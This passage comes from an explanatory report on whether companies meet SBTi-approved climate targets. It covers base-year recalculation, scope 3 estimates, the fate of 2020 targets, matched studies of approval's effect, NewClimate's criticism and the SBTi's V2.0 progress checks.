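Suppose instead that the bottle maker sells a plant that emitted 30,000 tonnes and changes nothing else. Its emissions fall from 100,000 to 70,000 tonnes, which looks like a 30% cut and 71% of the promised reduction, but the plant still emits as much as before under its new owner. To correct for this, the company has to recalculate its base year as though it had never owned the plant. Base-year emissions become 70,000 tonnes, the 2030 limit becomes 40,600, and progress is zero. If the company buys a plant, it adds the plant's past emissions to the base year, so the correction works in its favour.

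V2.0 requires a recalculation when changes add up to 5% or more of the base-year emissions in any one scope. These changes include mergers, sales, and outsourcing that moves emissions from one scope to another. At the end of the cycle, the company must also consider errors and changes in method. Changes below the threshold can go uncorrected. For the bottle maker, the threshold is 3,000 tonnes in scope 1 and 2,000 in scope 2. It could therefore sell workshops that emitted almost 5,000 tonnes across the two scopes and count those emissions as nearly 12% of its promised cut.

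Growth causes a different problem for intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output. A company can meet such a target while its total emissions rise, as with the furniture maker's chairs. Intensity targets can still be useful because they show whether a growing company is making its product more cleanly, whereas a company can meet an absolute target simply by losing customers. But a verifier has to check output as well as emissions. If the target is per euro of revenue, a rise in prices lowers the ratio even when the factories are unchanged.

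In V2.0, the SBTi removed the intensity option for scope 2 and the scope 3 methods based on a 7% yearly cut, which were not supported by a science-based pathway. It kept intensity targets for scope 1, which are tied to sector pathways.

### Scope 3 estimates

Scope 3 figures are weaker evidence because the emissions come from other companies' sites. A company often has to estimate them by multiplying what it spent by an industry average. If the bottle maker spends €20 million on soda ash, and the average is 1.5 kilograms of emissions per euro, it reports 30,000 tonnes. If it then switches to a supplier that emits half as much but charges 10% more, the estimate rises to 33,000 tonnes while the real emissions halve. It could correct this by using the supplier's own data, but it would then have to revise the base year too, to separate the change in method from the change in emissions.

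Two companies in the same sector with similar operations can report different scope 3 totals, as Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) points out. *An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures* leaves scope 3 out of its analysis of company targets because the reporting was "sparse and highly anomalous". V2.0 requires companies to disclose material data gaps and their use of estimates. It also lets them promise to raise the share of suppliers on a path to net zero instead of setting a target in tonnes. A verifier can count suppliers more easily than their emissions, but Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that such targets work.

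### What a verifier would need to see

A verifier would first need the exact wording of the target, including the scopes it covers, whether it is absolute or per unit, and which scope 2 figure decides the result. If the wording doesn't specify the scope 2 figure, the company can wait until 2030 and choose whichever figure meets the target.

The verifier would then need records for both 2020 and 2030:

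- gas invoices and meter readings from each site, to support scope 1
- electricity bills, the grid averages used, and registry entries showing where and when each certificate originated and that the company retired it, so that nobody else can use it
- a list of every site the company bought, sold, closed or outsourced, with its emissions
- production figures, if the target is per unit
- the methods and supplier data behind scope 3, including any changes between the two years.

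Outsiders have often lacked even the basic information needed to track a company's progress. *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned*, a review of early research, describes two attempts to track companies' progress using their disclosures. The SBTi could not assess 49% of the targets in its own study, because 34% had no data and 15% had poor data. The other research team had to leave out 21%.

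With full records, a verifier could also explain the result. The bottle maker's location-based emissions fell by 10,000 tonnes. The furnaces account for 6,000 tonnes of that fall, and electricity accounts for the other 4,000. The company's extra electricity use would have added 8,000 tonnes at the 2020 grid average, but the cleaner grid reduced emissions by 12,000. Without the cleaner grid, the company's emissions would have risen by 2,000 tonnes.

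## How often are corporate climate targets met, and what follows a miss?

In the first large study of corporate climate targets that had reached their end date, about three in five companies reported meeting their target, one in twelve reported missing it, and nearly a third had stopped reporting on it before it ended. The companies that missed suffered no measurable penalty. But most companies in the study had no SBTi approval. The evidence on approved targets comes from early progress checks and comparisons with similar companies. It suggests that approved companies become somewhat more efficient, but researchers disagree about whether approval lowers their total emissions.

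### What became of the targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) examines 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The data come from companies' answers to a yearly questionnaire about their emissions and targets, sent by CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project. The study included only substantial targets, meaning those that covered more than 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. The average target was a 24% cut. Together the companies emitted 2.5 billion tonnes in scope 1 in 2020, about 5% of the world's emissions.

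The researchers sorted the companies by what each had last told CDP about its target. Companies reported their 2020 results in the 2021 questionnaire, so a company that still mentioned its target there had disclosed an outcome.

| Group | Last report on the target | Companies | Issued a press release on the outcome | Had press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 100% progress, or marked "achieved" | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
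| Failed | In 2021, short of 100% | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | Before 2021, short of 100% | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

The 633 companies in the first row are there because they said they had met a target. The researchers did not recalculate their emissions, and a company could have reached 100% by buying certificates, as the bottle maker did. The researchers did check that the failed companies had made smaller cuts than the successful ones, but those figures also came from the companies' answers to CDP. A company that missed any of its targets counted as failed, but the 633 may include some that met one target and stopped reporting another, because those counted as successful.

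A company can stop reporting on a target because it has replaced it with a more ambitious one. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reports that Finnair announced in 2017 that it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020 the airline's financial statements did not mention that target, so readers could not learn from them whether Finnair had met it. Finnair had by then set two more ambitious targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

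For some of the vanished targets, the researchers could work out the result themselves. They looked at companies that had promised an absolute cut and still disclosed their emissions for 2020. There were 117 of these, according to Columbia News Service, and 63.2% of them would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies in the group, about 202 would have missed, and the total would rise from 88 to 290:

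reported misses = 88 ÷ 1,041 ≈ 8%

reported and estimated misses = (88 + 202) ÷ 1,041 ≈ 28%

The second figure is a rough guide, because many of the other vanished targets were for emissions per unit of output, and companies may have met those at a different rate. But it shows how much the headline failure rate depends on which companies kept reporting.

The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of the companies in that group dropped their targets in 2020. Companies whose targets disappeared were also more likely than the successful companies to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The energy sector had only two reported failures, but about 39% of its companies let their targets disappear, the highest share of any sector.

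Targets also disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may be reporting successes that would prove false if checked. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the first would weaken the case that disclosure rules alone will make companies keep their promises.

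### How companies and the press reported the misses

None of the 88 companies that missed their targets issued a press release about it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and 26 of these reports acknowledged the miss. Only 16 used a word such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result to discover the miss.

News coverage followed the companies' own publicity. The researchers searched two databases of business news and found articles about three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had openly admitted the miss in their sustainability reports. Every company that issued a press release about a success also got coverage. The search relied on keywords in headlines, so it would have missed articles that mentioned a failed target only in the body text.

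The data are also hard for outsiders to check. Lu told Columbia News Service that the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. CDP has removed a public search function that gave access to a small number of company responses, though it licenses the data to academics at a discount.

### Penalties for missing and rewards for announcing

Jiang and colleagues tested whether investors reacted by examining share prices around three kinds of event: CDP's release of the 2020 data to investors in October 2021, the publication of sustainability reports by companies that missed their targets, and news articles about outcomes. They compared each company's three-day return with the return predicted from the wider market and found no significant difference for any of the three.

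Researchers compared companies that missed their climate targets with companies that met them, before and after the results came out. Those that missed did not face significantly more shareholder proposals on the environment, more hostile press coverage or lower environmental scores from two large rating providers, MSCI and Refinitiv. The one exception was that MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

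With only 88 companies in the sample that missed their targets, a modest penalty could have gone undetected. But the researchers tested several reasons observers might have chosen to be lenient, and none explained the result. They excluded the industries hit hardest by the pandemic, looked only at high-emitting industries, and checked whether investors had already reacted when companies fell behind in 2018 and 2019.

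The three failures that reached the news suggest that publicity affects what follows a missed target. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% relative to the market and FedEx's fell 4.2%. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are far too few to establish that publicity was the cause, since other news could have moved their shares. If it was the cause, only the companies that admitted a failure were penalized for it.

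In Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, Lu pointed out that nobody can learn from a failure when the company stops reporting on it. FedEx, by contrast, explained that sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, and trade publications then covered the shortage.

After companies announced their 2020 targets, by contrast, their long-term press sentiment and their environmental scores from both rating providers improved significantly. The press covered the announcements of 89 companies and the outcomes of 51.

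Shareholders seem to have been less impressed than the raters and the press. The 2020 targets had no significant effect on share prices when companies announced them. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined a larger sample of 2,417 announcements and found that prices fell slightly on average. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose prices fell most later cut their emissions more. This would make sense if investors expect a serious target to cost money. A company that wants good environmental scores without upsetting its shareholders might then prefer a target that investors do not take seriously.

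The study of 2020 targets has other limits. Companies chose whether to set these targets, and those that did were more valuable and had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP. The pandemic could also have changed the results in either direction. A company whose factory closed for part of 2020 would emit less and might meet its absolute target by accident, while a company that postponed an investment might miss. The 2025 targets offer a second test in a more normal year. When Trellis asked Lu what a repeat of the study would find, Lu said, "I hope the results would be different."

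### Early progress on validated targets

The 1,041 companies disclosed their targets to CDP, which does not approve them the way the SBTi does. Most of these companies cannot have had an SBTi-approved target, because only 398 companies worldwide had one at the end of June 2020 (Giesekam, Norman and colleagues, 2021, *Science-Based Targets*). Companies with approved targets could meet them more often than the rest, because they volunteered for a stricter scheme, or less often, because their targets are harder.

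Giesekam and colleagues made the first public attempt to check whether companies were meeting their SBTi-approved targets. They started with the 92 companies whose targets had been approved by the end of February 2018 and found usable data for 81. These companies had 133 targets, because an approval often covers several, such as one for scopes 1 and 2 and another for scope 3. The researchers compared the latest emissions for each target with a straight-line path from the base year to the target year. Companies had already achieved 21% of the targets, were on schedule for 44%, and were behind on 35%.

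The results are worse when counted by company. Of the 81 companies, 49% were behind on at least one target, and 23% were behind on all their targets. Scope 3 was the main difficulty. Companies had achieved or were on schedule for 75% of the targets that covered only scopes 1 and 2, but 52% of those that included scope 3. They did about as well on targets per unit of output as on absolute targets, and the companies on schedule with their per-unit targets had also reduced their total emissions.

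It is also doubtful how much the targets contributed to the early successes. Of the 28 targets that companies had fully achieved, 25 were more than 40% complete by the end of the year they were approved, and some were already fully met. Fujitsu, for example, promised to cut part of its scope 3 emissions by 30% between 2013 and 2030. The SBTi approved the target in August 2017, but Fujitsu's emissions from these sources were apparently below the 2030 limit before the SBTi launched.

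The SBTi's rules at the time barred targets that companies had already achieved, but Giesekam and colleagues could not tell whether the SBTi had applied this rule to the earliest applicants. There could also have been innocent explanations, such as a steep cut made while an application was under review or a later correction to a company's past figures. The SBTi later required a target's ambition to be judged from a recent year as well as from the base year, which addresses part of the problem. For the first group of companies, though, it remained unclear whether approval had led to cuts or rewarded cuts already made.

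*Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress* (Ruiz Manuel and Blok, 2023) examines 102 very large companies that belonged to the SBTi, to RE100 (a group of companies that promise to use only renewable electricity) or to both. Between 2015 and 2019, these companies cut their combined scope 1 and 2 emissions by 35.6%, from 809 million tonnes to 521 million. The SBTi members with absolute targets cut their emissions by an average of 7.8% a year, well above the rate they had promised.

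Eight of the 102 companies made 86% of the total reduction. All eight belonged to the SBTi, and five were electricity generators and three were energy-intensive manufacturers. They cut about 248 million tonnes, while the other 94 companies together cut about 40 million. Those 94 showed little sign of reducing emissions from their own sites and made progress mainly by buying renewable electricity. Across the sample, 71% of purchased renewable electricity came through arrangements that were undisclosed or unlikely to add new generation.

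Even the eight companies' cuts may have had little to do with the SBTi. Ruiz Manuel and Blok found that the members' emissions in 2015 were 36 million tonnes higher than the combined base-year emissions in their targets. Many base years were later than 2015, so some companies' emissions had already fallen before the period their targets covered. The researchers concluded that the reductions might have continued earlier trends. For example, if a power company was closing old coal plants for commercial reasons, the resulting cuts would still appear in the data as a large success for its climate target.

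### Why approved companies may have been cutting anyway

Approved companies may already differ from others before they apply. For example, a brewery that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2015 might have cut 4,500 tonnes a year since then by gradually replacing its boilers. Its managers notice that this already exceeds the SBTi's minimum of 4.2% a year, and they apply for approval. A rival brewery with flat emissions doesn't apply, because it would have to pay for new equipment to meet the minimum.

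Over the next five years, the first brewery carries on as before and cuts another 22,500 tonnes, while the rival cuts nothing. Someone who simply compared the two breweries would attribute the whole difference to the approved target, although the target changed nothing. Researchers call this a selection effect.

The evidence that companies select themselves in this way is fairly strong. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) found that large and profitable companies with high environmental scores were more likely to adopt approved targets, and that high emitters were less likely to do so, once the researchers accounted for size and other characteristics. The paper also cites earlier work by Freiberg and colleagues, who found that companies with a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets were more likely to seek the SBTi's approval.

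Approval may still have an effect. Managers who planned to replace the boilers anyway might do it sooner, or keep to the plan in a bad year, because they had promised it in public. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare each approved company with one that was on a similar path and didn't seek approval.

### Comparisons with similar companies

Sun and colleagues used data up to 2021 to compare changes in scope 1 and 2 emissions between 377 companies with approved targets and 377 without. They chose the companies to be similar in revenue, staff, profit margin, environmental score and emissions before approval. This design would largely solve the brewery problem, because it would ideally compare a brewery that was already replacing its boilers with another that was doing the same.

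After approval, companies' emissions were about 8.5% lower than expected from the comparison group's trend, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stricter pairing of companies left only 172 approved ones and gave a similar estimate of about 9%, which was statistically significant. The gap seemed to widen over time, reaching about 52% by the fifth year, though only six companies had been in the scheme that long.

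"No significant effect" is therefore a fair description of the main result, but the researchers did not show that the effect was zero. Most of the companies had received approval in 2020 or 2021, which left little time to change their factories. In some versions of the analysis, companies that already had unusually low emissions for their industry improved more than the others. The highest emitters did not improve significantly more than the rest.

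Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, found that companies with approved targets cut their scope 1 emissions by 5.1% more in the following year than other companies did. The difference disappeared when they accounted for whether an outside practitioner had assured the company's emissions data. Companies that pay for assurance may be more serious about cutting emissions and also more likely to seek the SBTi's approval. The researchers counted only net-zero targets and targets to cut emissions by more than 75%, so they would have treated the furniture maker, with its 46.2% target, as a company without one.

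All such matching studies are weakened because researchers can pair companies on their past emissions but not on their private plans. A company that has already ordered an electric furnace when it applies for approval may look identical to a competitor that has ordered nothing. When the furnace arrives, the company's emissions will fall, and the researchers will attribute the drop to the target.

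Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, tried to avoid this problem by finding an outside event that pushed some companies towards approval regardless of their plans. In 2018, CDP and ICLEI, a network of local governments, launched a joint system for cities and regions to report on climate action. Countries joined it at different times. The researchers argued that the system made climate action more visible and put pressure on local companies, but was otherwise unconnected to those companies' emissions.

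They found that the system raised the share of companies with SBTi targets by 3.7 percentage points and reduced emissions per unit of revenue by 0.047% a year across all the companies exposed to it. If the reduction came entirely from the extra companies that adopted targets, the effect on each of them was much larger:

effect of adoption = 0.047% ÷ 0.037 ≈ 1.3% a year

The researchers' unrounded figure is 1.26%. They found no significant effect on total emissions. If a company's revenue grows by 3% a year and its emissions per euro of revenue fall by 1.26% a year, its total emissions still rise by about 1.7% a year.

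The calculation assumes that the reporting system influenced companies only by leading them to adopt targets. Dividing by 0.037 multiplies the average reduction by 27, so it would also multiply any small effect the system had in another way, such as by encouraging cities to help local firms save energy. Coqueret and colleagues looked for signs that countries entered the system at the same time as they tightened their environmental policies, and found none. That makes the assumption more plausible, although no test can rule out every other route. The estimate also applies only to companies that the system persuaded to adopt targets, and companies that would have sought approval anyway might respond differently.

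Different measures of emissions may explain some of the disagreement. Schüder and colleagues matched 3,113 listed companies in Europe, North America and Asia, followed them for up to four years after joining the SBTi, and analysed each scope separately. Participants improved in scope 1 and market-based scope 2, but not measurably in location-based scope 2 or scope 3.

One would expect this pattern if participants made real changes at their own sites but dealt with electricity mainly through certificates and contracts. The pattern also helps explain why a study that uses market-based figures can find a large benefit where another finds none. The lack of measurable progress in scope 3 is the most worrying result, because scope 3 makes up a large share of many companies' emissions.

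### The SBTi's figures

The SBTi describes its members' progress more favourably. In its progress report for 2021, it stated that companies with approved targets had cut their scope 1 and 2 emissions by 29% between 2015 and 2020. That is almost 6% of the 2015 level each year, faster than the 4.2% the SBTi requires. Coqueret and colleagues cite the same report as showing that the companies' emissions fell by 12% in 2020, while emissions in their home economies fell by 10%.

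The 29% figure measures the change in members' emissions, but not what that change would have been without the SBTi. The period it covers ends in a pandemic year, and a few large power companies can dominate such a total, as they did in Ruiz Manuel and Blok's sample. The figure also depends on how companies counted their electricity, since Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues found that certificates can inflate a reported cut. The 2020 comparison is more informative, but differences in industry or in companies' earlier plans could easily explain a gap of two percentage points.

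In one of its progress reports, the SBTi said that the data came from companies' own public reporting and warned readers not to treat them as confirmation that a company had made progress or achieved its target. Readers can easily miss this warning when a figure from the report appears by itself on a web page.

More recently, SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* cited several studies in which companies with validated targets cut their emissions more than their peers. One group of researchers it cites had earlier published a matched comparison of European and North American companies, *Joining multi-stakeholder initiatives to fight climate change* (Romito and Vurro, 2023). Such studies deserve more weight than the SBTi's totals because they include companies outside the scheme, but they should be read alongside the less favourable results of Sun and colleagues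 and of Berg and colleagues.

The same page reports that 86% of companies said setting a target had sped up their emissions cuts. The companies were judging their own decision to set a target, so the figure is better evidence of their satisfaction with that decision than of faster cuts.

Some companies do meet their targets. In SBTi's *9 in 10 companies say science-based targets deliver positive business impact*, the Economist Group said that by 2024 it had cut its emissions by 34% from 2020, exceeding the target it set in 2021. It has since adopted a new target of 43% by 2030. But as the 2020 targets showed, companies publicize successes much more readily than failures, so such stories can't show how often validated targets are met.

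### Dropping a validated target

Air New Zealand was unusually public about dropping its climate target. The SBTi had approved the airline's target to cut carbon intensity by 28.9% between 2019 and 2030. In July 2024 the airline announced that it was abandoning the target and withdrawing from the SBTi. It blamed delays in the delivery of more efficient aircraft, the price and supply of alternative jet fuel, and a lack of supportive policy.

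Air New Zealand does not control how quickly manufacturers build aircraft, and conditions might have improved in the six years it had left. By withdrawing its 2030 target, it avoided a formal miss. If researchers later classify the outcomes of 2030 targets as Jiang and colleagues did, they will count the airline among the companies whose targets disappeared, even though it explained its decision at the time.

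The SBTi's rules did not penalize companies for leaving and did not require the airline to show that it had tried everything within its control. Under V2.0, a company in this position could instead keep its target, miss it, and argue at the End-of-cycle Assessment that it had made its best efforts. That would give the public a final figure and an explanation. But V2.0 does not prevent a company from withdrawing before the assessment, and a company that expects to do badly has the most reason to withdraw.

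## What do critics say about approval without checks on delivery, and how has the SBTi replied?

Much of the most detailed criticism of the SBTi comes from NewClimate Institute, a German nonprofit. Its researchers say that the SBTi approves weak targets, and that companies get credit for setting targets while hardly anyone checks whether they meet them. The SBTi has a partial answer to the first criticism, but its early answers to the second were mostly about what it knows about targets rather than results. Critics generally welcomed the progress checks in V2.0, and NewClimate described them more generously than the SBTi did.

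### How NewClimate rates companies

NewClimate publishes its assessments in the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which it produces with Carbon Market Watch, another nonprofit. NewClimate Institute (2026) counted four editions since 2022, covering 55 large companies in 15 sectors. No company has received the top rating for its overall strategy.

The researchers piece together each company's strategy from its sustainability reports, press releases and answers to CDP, then give it two ratings on a five-point scale. The transparency rating measures how much of the information needed to judge the strategy is public, and the integrity rating measures the strategy's quality, credibility and completeness. A company that fully disclosed a poor plan could score well on transparency and badly on integrity. The ratings cover how the company tracks its emissions, what targets it sets, how it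 is changing its business, and what it does about the emissions that remain.

*Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (Hans, Smit and colleagues, 2025) added a test of progress on "key transitions", the changes that a sector must make to cut its emissions deeply. One such transition for a carmaker is to sell only electric vehicles, and one for a food company might be to stop buying crops grown on cleared forest. The researchers chose up to six transitions for each company and compared its progress over the past five years with what a 1.5°C pathway would require. They found that carmakers' progress on electric sales was stagnating. H&M had done better by increasing its suppliers' use of renewable electricity, and Danone and Mars had made progress on deforestation. For many other transitions, the companies had not published enough for the researchers to judge.

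The 2025 edition examined 20 companies in detail, five each from food, technology, fashion and car manufacturing. The SBTi had validated a near-term target for 16 of them. The table compares the overall integrity ratings with the SBTi's decisions as of June 2025.

| Overall integrity | Validated near-term target | No validated near-term target |
|---|---|---|
| High or reasonable | None | None |
| Moderate | adidas, Apple, Danone, H&M, Inditex | Google, Stellantis |
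| Low | Ford, General Motors, lululemon, Mars, Microsoft, Nestlé, Volkswagen | Amazon |
| Very low | Meta, PepsiCo, Shein, Toyota | JBS |

Eleven of the 16 companies with SBTi-validated targets received low or very low ratings from NewClimate, so SBTi approval doesn't guarantee a good rating. Only four companies had no validated targets, which is too few to compare the two groups.

These ratings are judgements, and other assessors reach different ones. The rating company MSCI put Meta's targets in line with 1.3°C of warming, while Hans and colleagues placed Meta in their lowest category. The researchers did not audit any company's figures, and they warn that a poor rating can result from too little disclosure rather than a weak strategy.

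### Weak targets and unexamined results

NewClimate Institute said in *Slow improvement in companies’ climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* that the SBTi had validated most of the companies in the Monitor even though their targets were inadequate. NewClimate's main example is Shein, the online fashion retailer. In May 2025 the SBTi validated Shein's targets for 2030 and 2050 as consistent with 1.5°C. Hans and colleagues rated the 2030 target "very poor", and NewClimate calculates that Shein could meet it while emitting more than twice as much as in 2021.

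A target can allow a company to emit more than it did a few years earlier if its emissions rose steeply before its base year. Suppose a clothing company emitted 4 million tonnes in 2021 and 12 million in 2023. If it uses 2023 as its base year and promises a 25% cut, its limit is 9 million tonnes, which is 2.25 times its 2021 emissions.

The SBTi answers this complaint mainly by saying that NewClimate judged some older targets by newer expectations and held scope 3 targets to a stricter pathway than the SBTi does. Both points explain some of the conflicting verdicts, but the first cannot explain the conflict over Shein, because its targets were new.

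The second complaint is about delivery. In an October 2025 opinion article for Reuters, researchers from NewClimate Institute wrote that the system "rewards ambition over action, with weak scrutiny" of whether companies keep their commitments. They cited Jiang and colleagues' finding that the press had covered hardly any of the missed or abandoned 2020 targets. They also pointed out that companies did not have to publish a detailed plan when announcing a target, which left journalists and investors little to track.

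A stricter minimum would not solve this problem, because under the old rules the SBTi still would not have checked whether Shein met it.

The Monitor is better evidence for the first complaint than for the second. A low rating usually means that a company's targets are weak or unclear, or that it has no convincing plan for meeting them. It does not mean that the company has missed a target. Because the published data were too patchy, Hans and colleagues could not establish how far the 20 companies had cut their total emissions. They also could not work out what the 2030 target amounted to across the whole value chain for 16 of the 55 companies covered since 2022.

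Those gaps also support the second complaint. If specialists who spend days on one company can't tell whether it is on course, an ordinary investor has little chance. The gaps can be large. In its report for 2024, its first under the European Union's new sustainability reporting rules, Volkswagen disclosed the scope 3 emissions of its truck subsidiary, Traton, which its earlier published totals had left out. Those emissions came to more than 343 million tonnes, or roughly 43% of the group's total by the researchers' count.

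### The SBTi's reply in 2023

The SBTi gave its fullest reply to the Monitor's second edition, which came out on 13 February 2023. According to NewClimate Institute's *Climate pledges of leading companies are misleading and go less than halfway* (2023), 15 of the 24 companies in that edition had strategies of low or very low integrity. The same day, the SBTi put out a short statement welcoming the call for more accountability (SBTi, 2023). It also published a longer technical response (SBTi, 2023).

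The SBTi argued that NewClimate sees only what companies publish, whereas the SBTi reviews far more, including commercially sensitive material. This is true, and it matters for judging a target. Suppose a food company has privately shown the SBTi which farms its emissions come from. The SBTi can then check whether the target covers enough of those emissions, while an outsider who sees only one published total might reasonably call the target unclear.

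But the extra material is about the target. In a reply to *MIT Technology Review* three months later, the SBTi (2023) said that companies submit targets and time frames, with documents showing how they calculated them. Companies submit these before approval, so they can't show what a company did afterwards. The SBTi acknowledged in one of its progress reports that it relied on companies' public reports to track progress, so it had no obvious advantage over NewClimate in assessing delivery.

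The technical response also contrasted the SBTi with initiatives that define good practice "without a mechanism to assess compliance". But the SBTi's mechanism assessed whether a target met its criteria, without checking whether the company achieved the target.

The SBTi's more direct reply was that it requires companies to publish their emissions and progress every year. That rule was loose, and the 2025 Monitor gives some idea of how well it worked. Of the 16 companies with validated near-term targets, only H&M and lululemon earned a "reasonable" rating for how they tracked and disclosed emissions. NewClimate asks for more than the SBTi did, including at least five years of figures for each major source of emissions, so a company could follow the SBTi's rule and still get a poor rating. Even so, annual reporting had not given outsiders what they needed to follow progress.

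The SBTi also pointed to a tougher policy on its public dashboard. Until January 2023, the dashboard stopped listing companies that promised to set a target and did not do so within 24 months. Since then, it has marked them "Commitment removed". Amazon's near-term entry carried this label in June 2025. The policy makes it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly, but it does not cover missed targets.

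To show that approval works, the SBTi added that companies with validated targets were cutting their scope 1 and 2 emissions by an average of 12% year on year. This is hard to square with its own figure of a 29% cut between 2015 and 2020:

cut after five years at 12% a year = 1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

The SBTi had reported a 12% fall for 2020 alone, and may have presented one pandemic year as a typical one.

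Finally, the SBTi said that it was producing annual progress reports and developing a framework for measuring, reporting and verifying progress, with a technical paper due by the end of 2023. Two years later, the latest progress report that outside reviewers found was from 2022. V2.0, with its End-of-cycle Assessment, followed in June 2026.

### Does the threat of failure deter ambition?

By then the SBTi had developed a different defence, about what should happen when a company falls short. It said in a set of questions and answers, *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), that the best-efforts principle already applies to targets set under the old rules, so companies behind on their 2030 targets may stay in the scheme on the same terms. The SBTi's *Our 2026-2030 strategy* adds that the principle matters most for scope 3, where results depend heavily on other companies.

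This approach rests on the argument that companies will set weaker targets, or none, if missing them has serious consequences. The SBTi does not put it so bluntly. It comes closest in its launch announcement, reproduced in SpecialChem's *SBTi publishes Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, which called ambitious targets "catalysts for action" and acknowledged that outside factors may affect progress.

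The argument works a little differently for the SBTi than for a company that sets its own target, because the SBTi fixes the minimum. Suppose the bottle maker is sure it can cut its emissions by 30% by 2030, but could reach the required 42% only if the grid operator provides a new connection in time. It can't ask the SBTi to approve 30%. If the SBTi expelled every company that missed its target, the bottle maker might stay out, set its own target of 25% and stop there. If the SBTi required only best efforts, the bottle maker might join, press the grid operator early and reach 36%. It would miss its target but cut 11 percentage points more than it would have outside the scheme.

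A lenient scheme also attracts companies that don't intend to meet their targets. A competitor that plans to cut only 5% can promise 42% too and use the SBTi's logo for years, because missing the target has few consequences. Whether leniency reduces emissions overall depends on how many companies of each kind join and how much the target changes what they do. Membership growth isn't enough to determine this, since both kinds count as members. In its questions and answers, the SBTi cites no evidence of how many companies stricter checks would drive away.

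The argument is also stronger against punishing a missed target than against measuring the shortfall. The SBTi could publish the bottle maker's 36% reduction next to the promised 42%, include the company's explanation, and let it set a new target. Readers could then tell it apart from the competitor that achieved 5%. The SBTi accepts part of this, because it expects companies to be fully transparent about any gap between performance and target.

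Some companies might find even publicity too risky. The SBTi tells companies that openness will help to "manage legal and reputational risks", which suggests that they worry about being sued or accused of greenwashing. But light consequences do not reliably make companies candid. Missing a 2020 target carried no measurable penalty, yet many companies stopped reporting before the target period ended. If companies will hide a likely miss even when the consequences are slight, a scheme that depends on their openness needs someone to notice when they stop reporting.

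### What reviewers asked for in V2.0

The ACT initiative judges whether companies' transition plans are credible. It is run by ADEME, the French public agency for ecological transition, and the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that assesses 2,000 large companies. Its *SBTi CNZ 2.0 Consultation* (May 2025) called the first draft of V2.0 a huge step forward and praised the outside assurance of emissions data and the new targets that take past performance into account.

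ADEME and the Alliance mainly wanted outsiders to be able to compare validated targets with actual results regularly. The draft let companies decide how often to report and by what method, and required a full account of progress only at the end of the cycle. Both organisations wanted the larger companies to report on each target at least once a year, and the SBTi to collect and publish the figures itself. They also suggested that companies disclose each year how much of their carbon budget, the total they could emit over the target period, they had already used. This would expose a company that put off all its cuts until the final year.

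ADEME and the Alliance also found a problem with the draft's "conformance claim", a statement that a company was following the standard. On their reading, a company far behind on its target could still make this claim until the target came up for renewal. Suppose the furniture maker had promised a 20% cut and its emissions had risen by 10% after four years. It could still have told customers that it conformed with the SBTi's standard, and many would have thought its emissions were falling. ADEME and the Alliance proposed that such claims appear only alongside actual progress, and that the SBTi introduce a "failed target" label, with room for the company to explain itself. They also noted that the draft had no safeguard against a company missing several targets in a row.

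They did share one of the worries behind best efforts, that stricter rules might put some companies off. They feared the cost would discourage the smallest firms.

ADEME and the World Benchmarking Alliance were more positive about the second draft. In the ACT initiative's *SBTi CNZ 2.0 2nd consultation* (2025), submitted that December, they said that monitoring had significantly improved because the SBTi now specified what companies had to disclose, including barriers and emerging gaps. They still wanted the results to appear on the SBTi's own dashboard, so that people could use one reliable database instead of searching thousands of company websites. At the least, they wanted regular progress reports with statistics on how many companies met their targets. The Alliance's *Joint response* (2025), which summarizes the same submission, still listed "an effective process for monitoring target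 progress" among the areas for improvement. ADEME and the Alliance have some stake in the outcome, since they also asked the SBTi to recommend their own method for writing transition plans.

NewClimate Institute responded to the second draft in the same month with *Second input for the update of the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2025), which said that the SBTi was growing from an "ex-ante validator", which judges targets in advance, into an "ex-post verifier" of results. The institute welcomed regular renewals and the proposed spot checks on companies suspected of misconduct, and "somewhat" agreed that the standard would make companies' climate action credible. But it wanted companies to renew their validations every two years instead of every five. It also asked the SBTi to publish complaints about companies that misrepresent their approval, and to explain on its dashboard what each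 kind of approval means.

The SBTi had also asked how to avoid a gap between the end of one target and the start of the next. NewClimate's first choice was to require ten-year targets alongside the five-year ones, so that a company would still have a target in force while the one that had just ended was being assessed. NewClimate ranked early renewal last, but the SBTi chose it.

| Proposal | Supporter | Outcome in V2.0 |
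|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress figures for each target | ACT initiative | Adopted |
| Results on the SBTi's dashboard | ACT initiative | Partly adopted: "relevant information" after the five-year assessment |
| A "failed target" label | ACT initiative | None announced |
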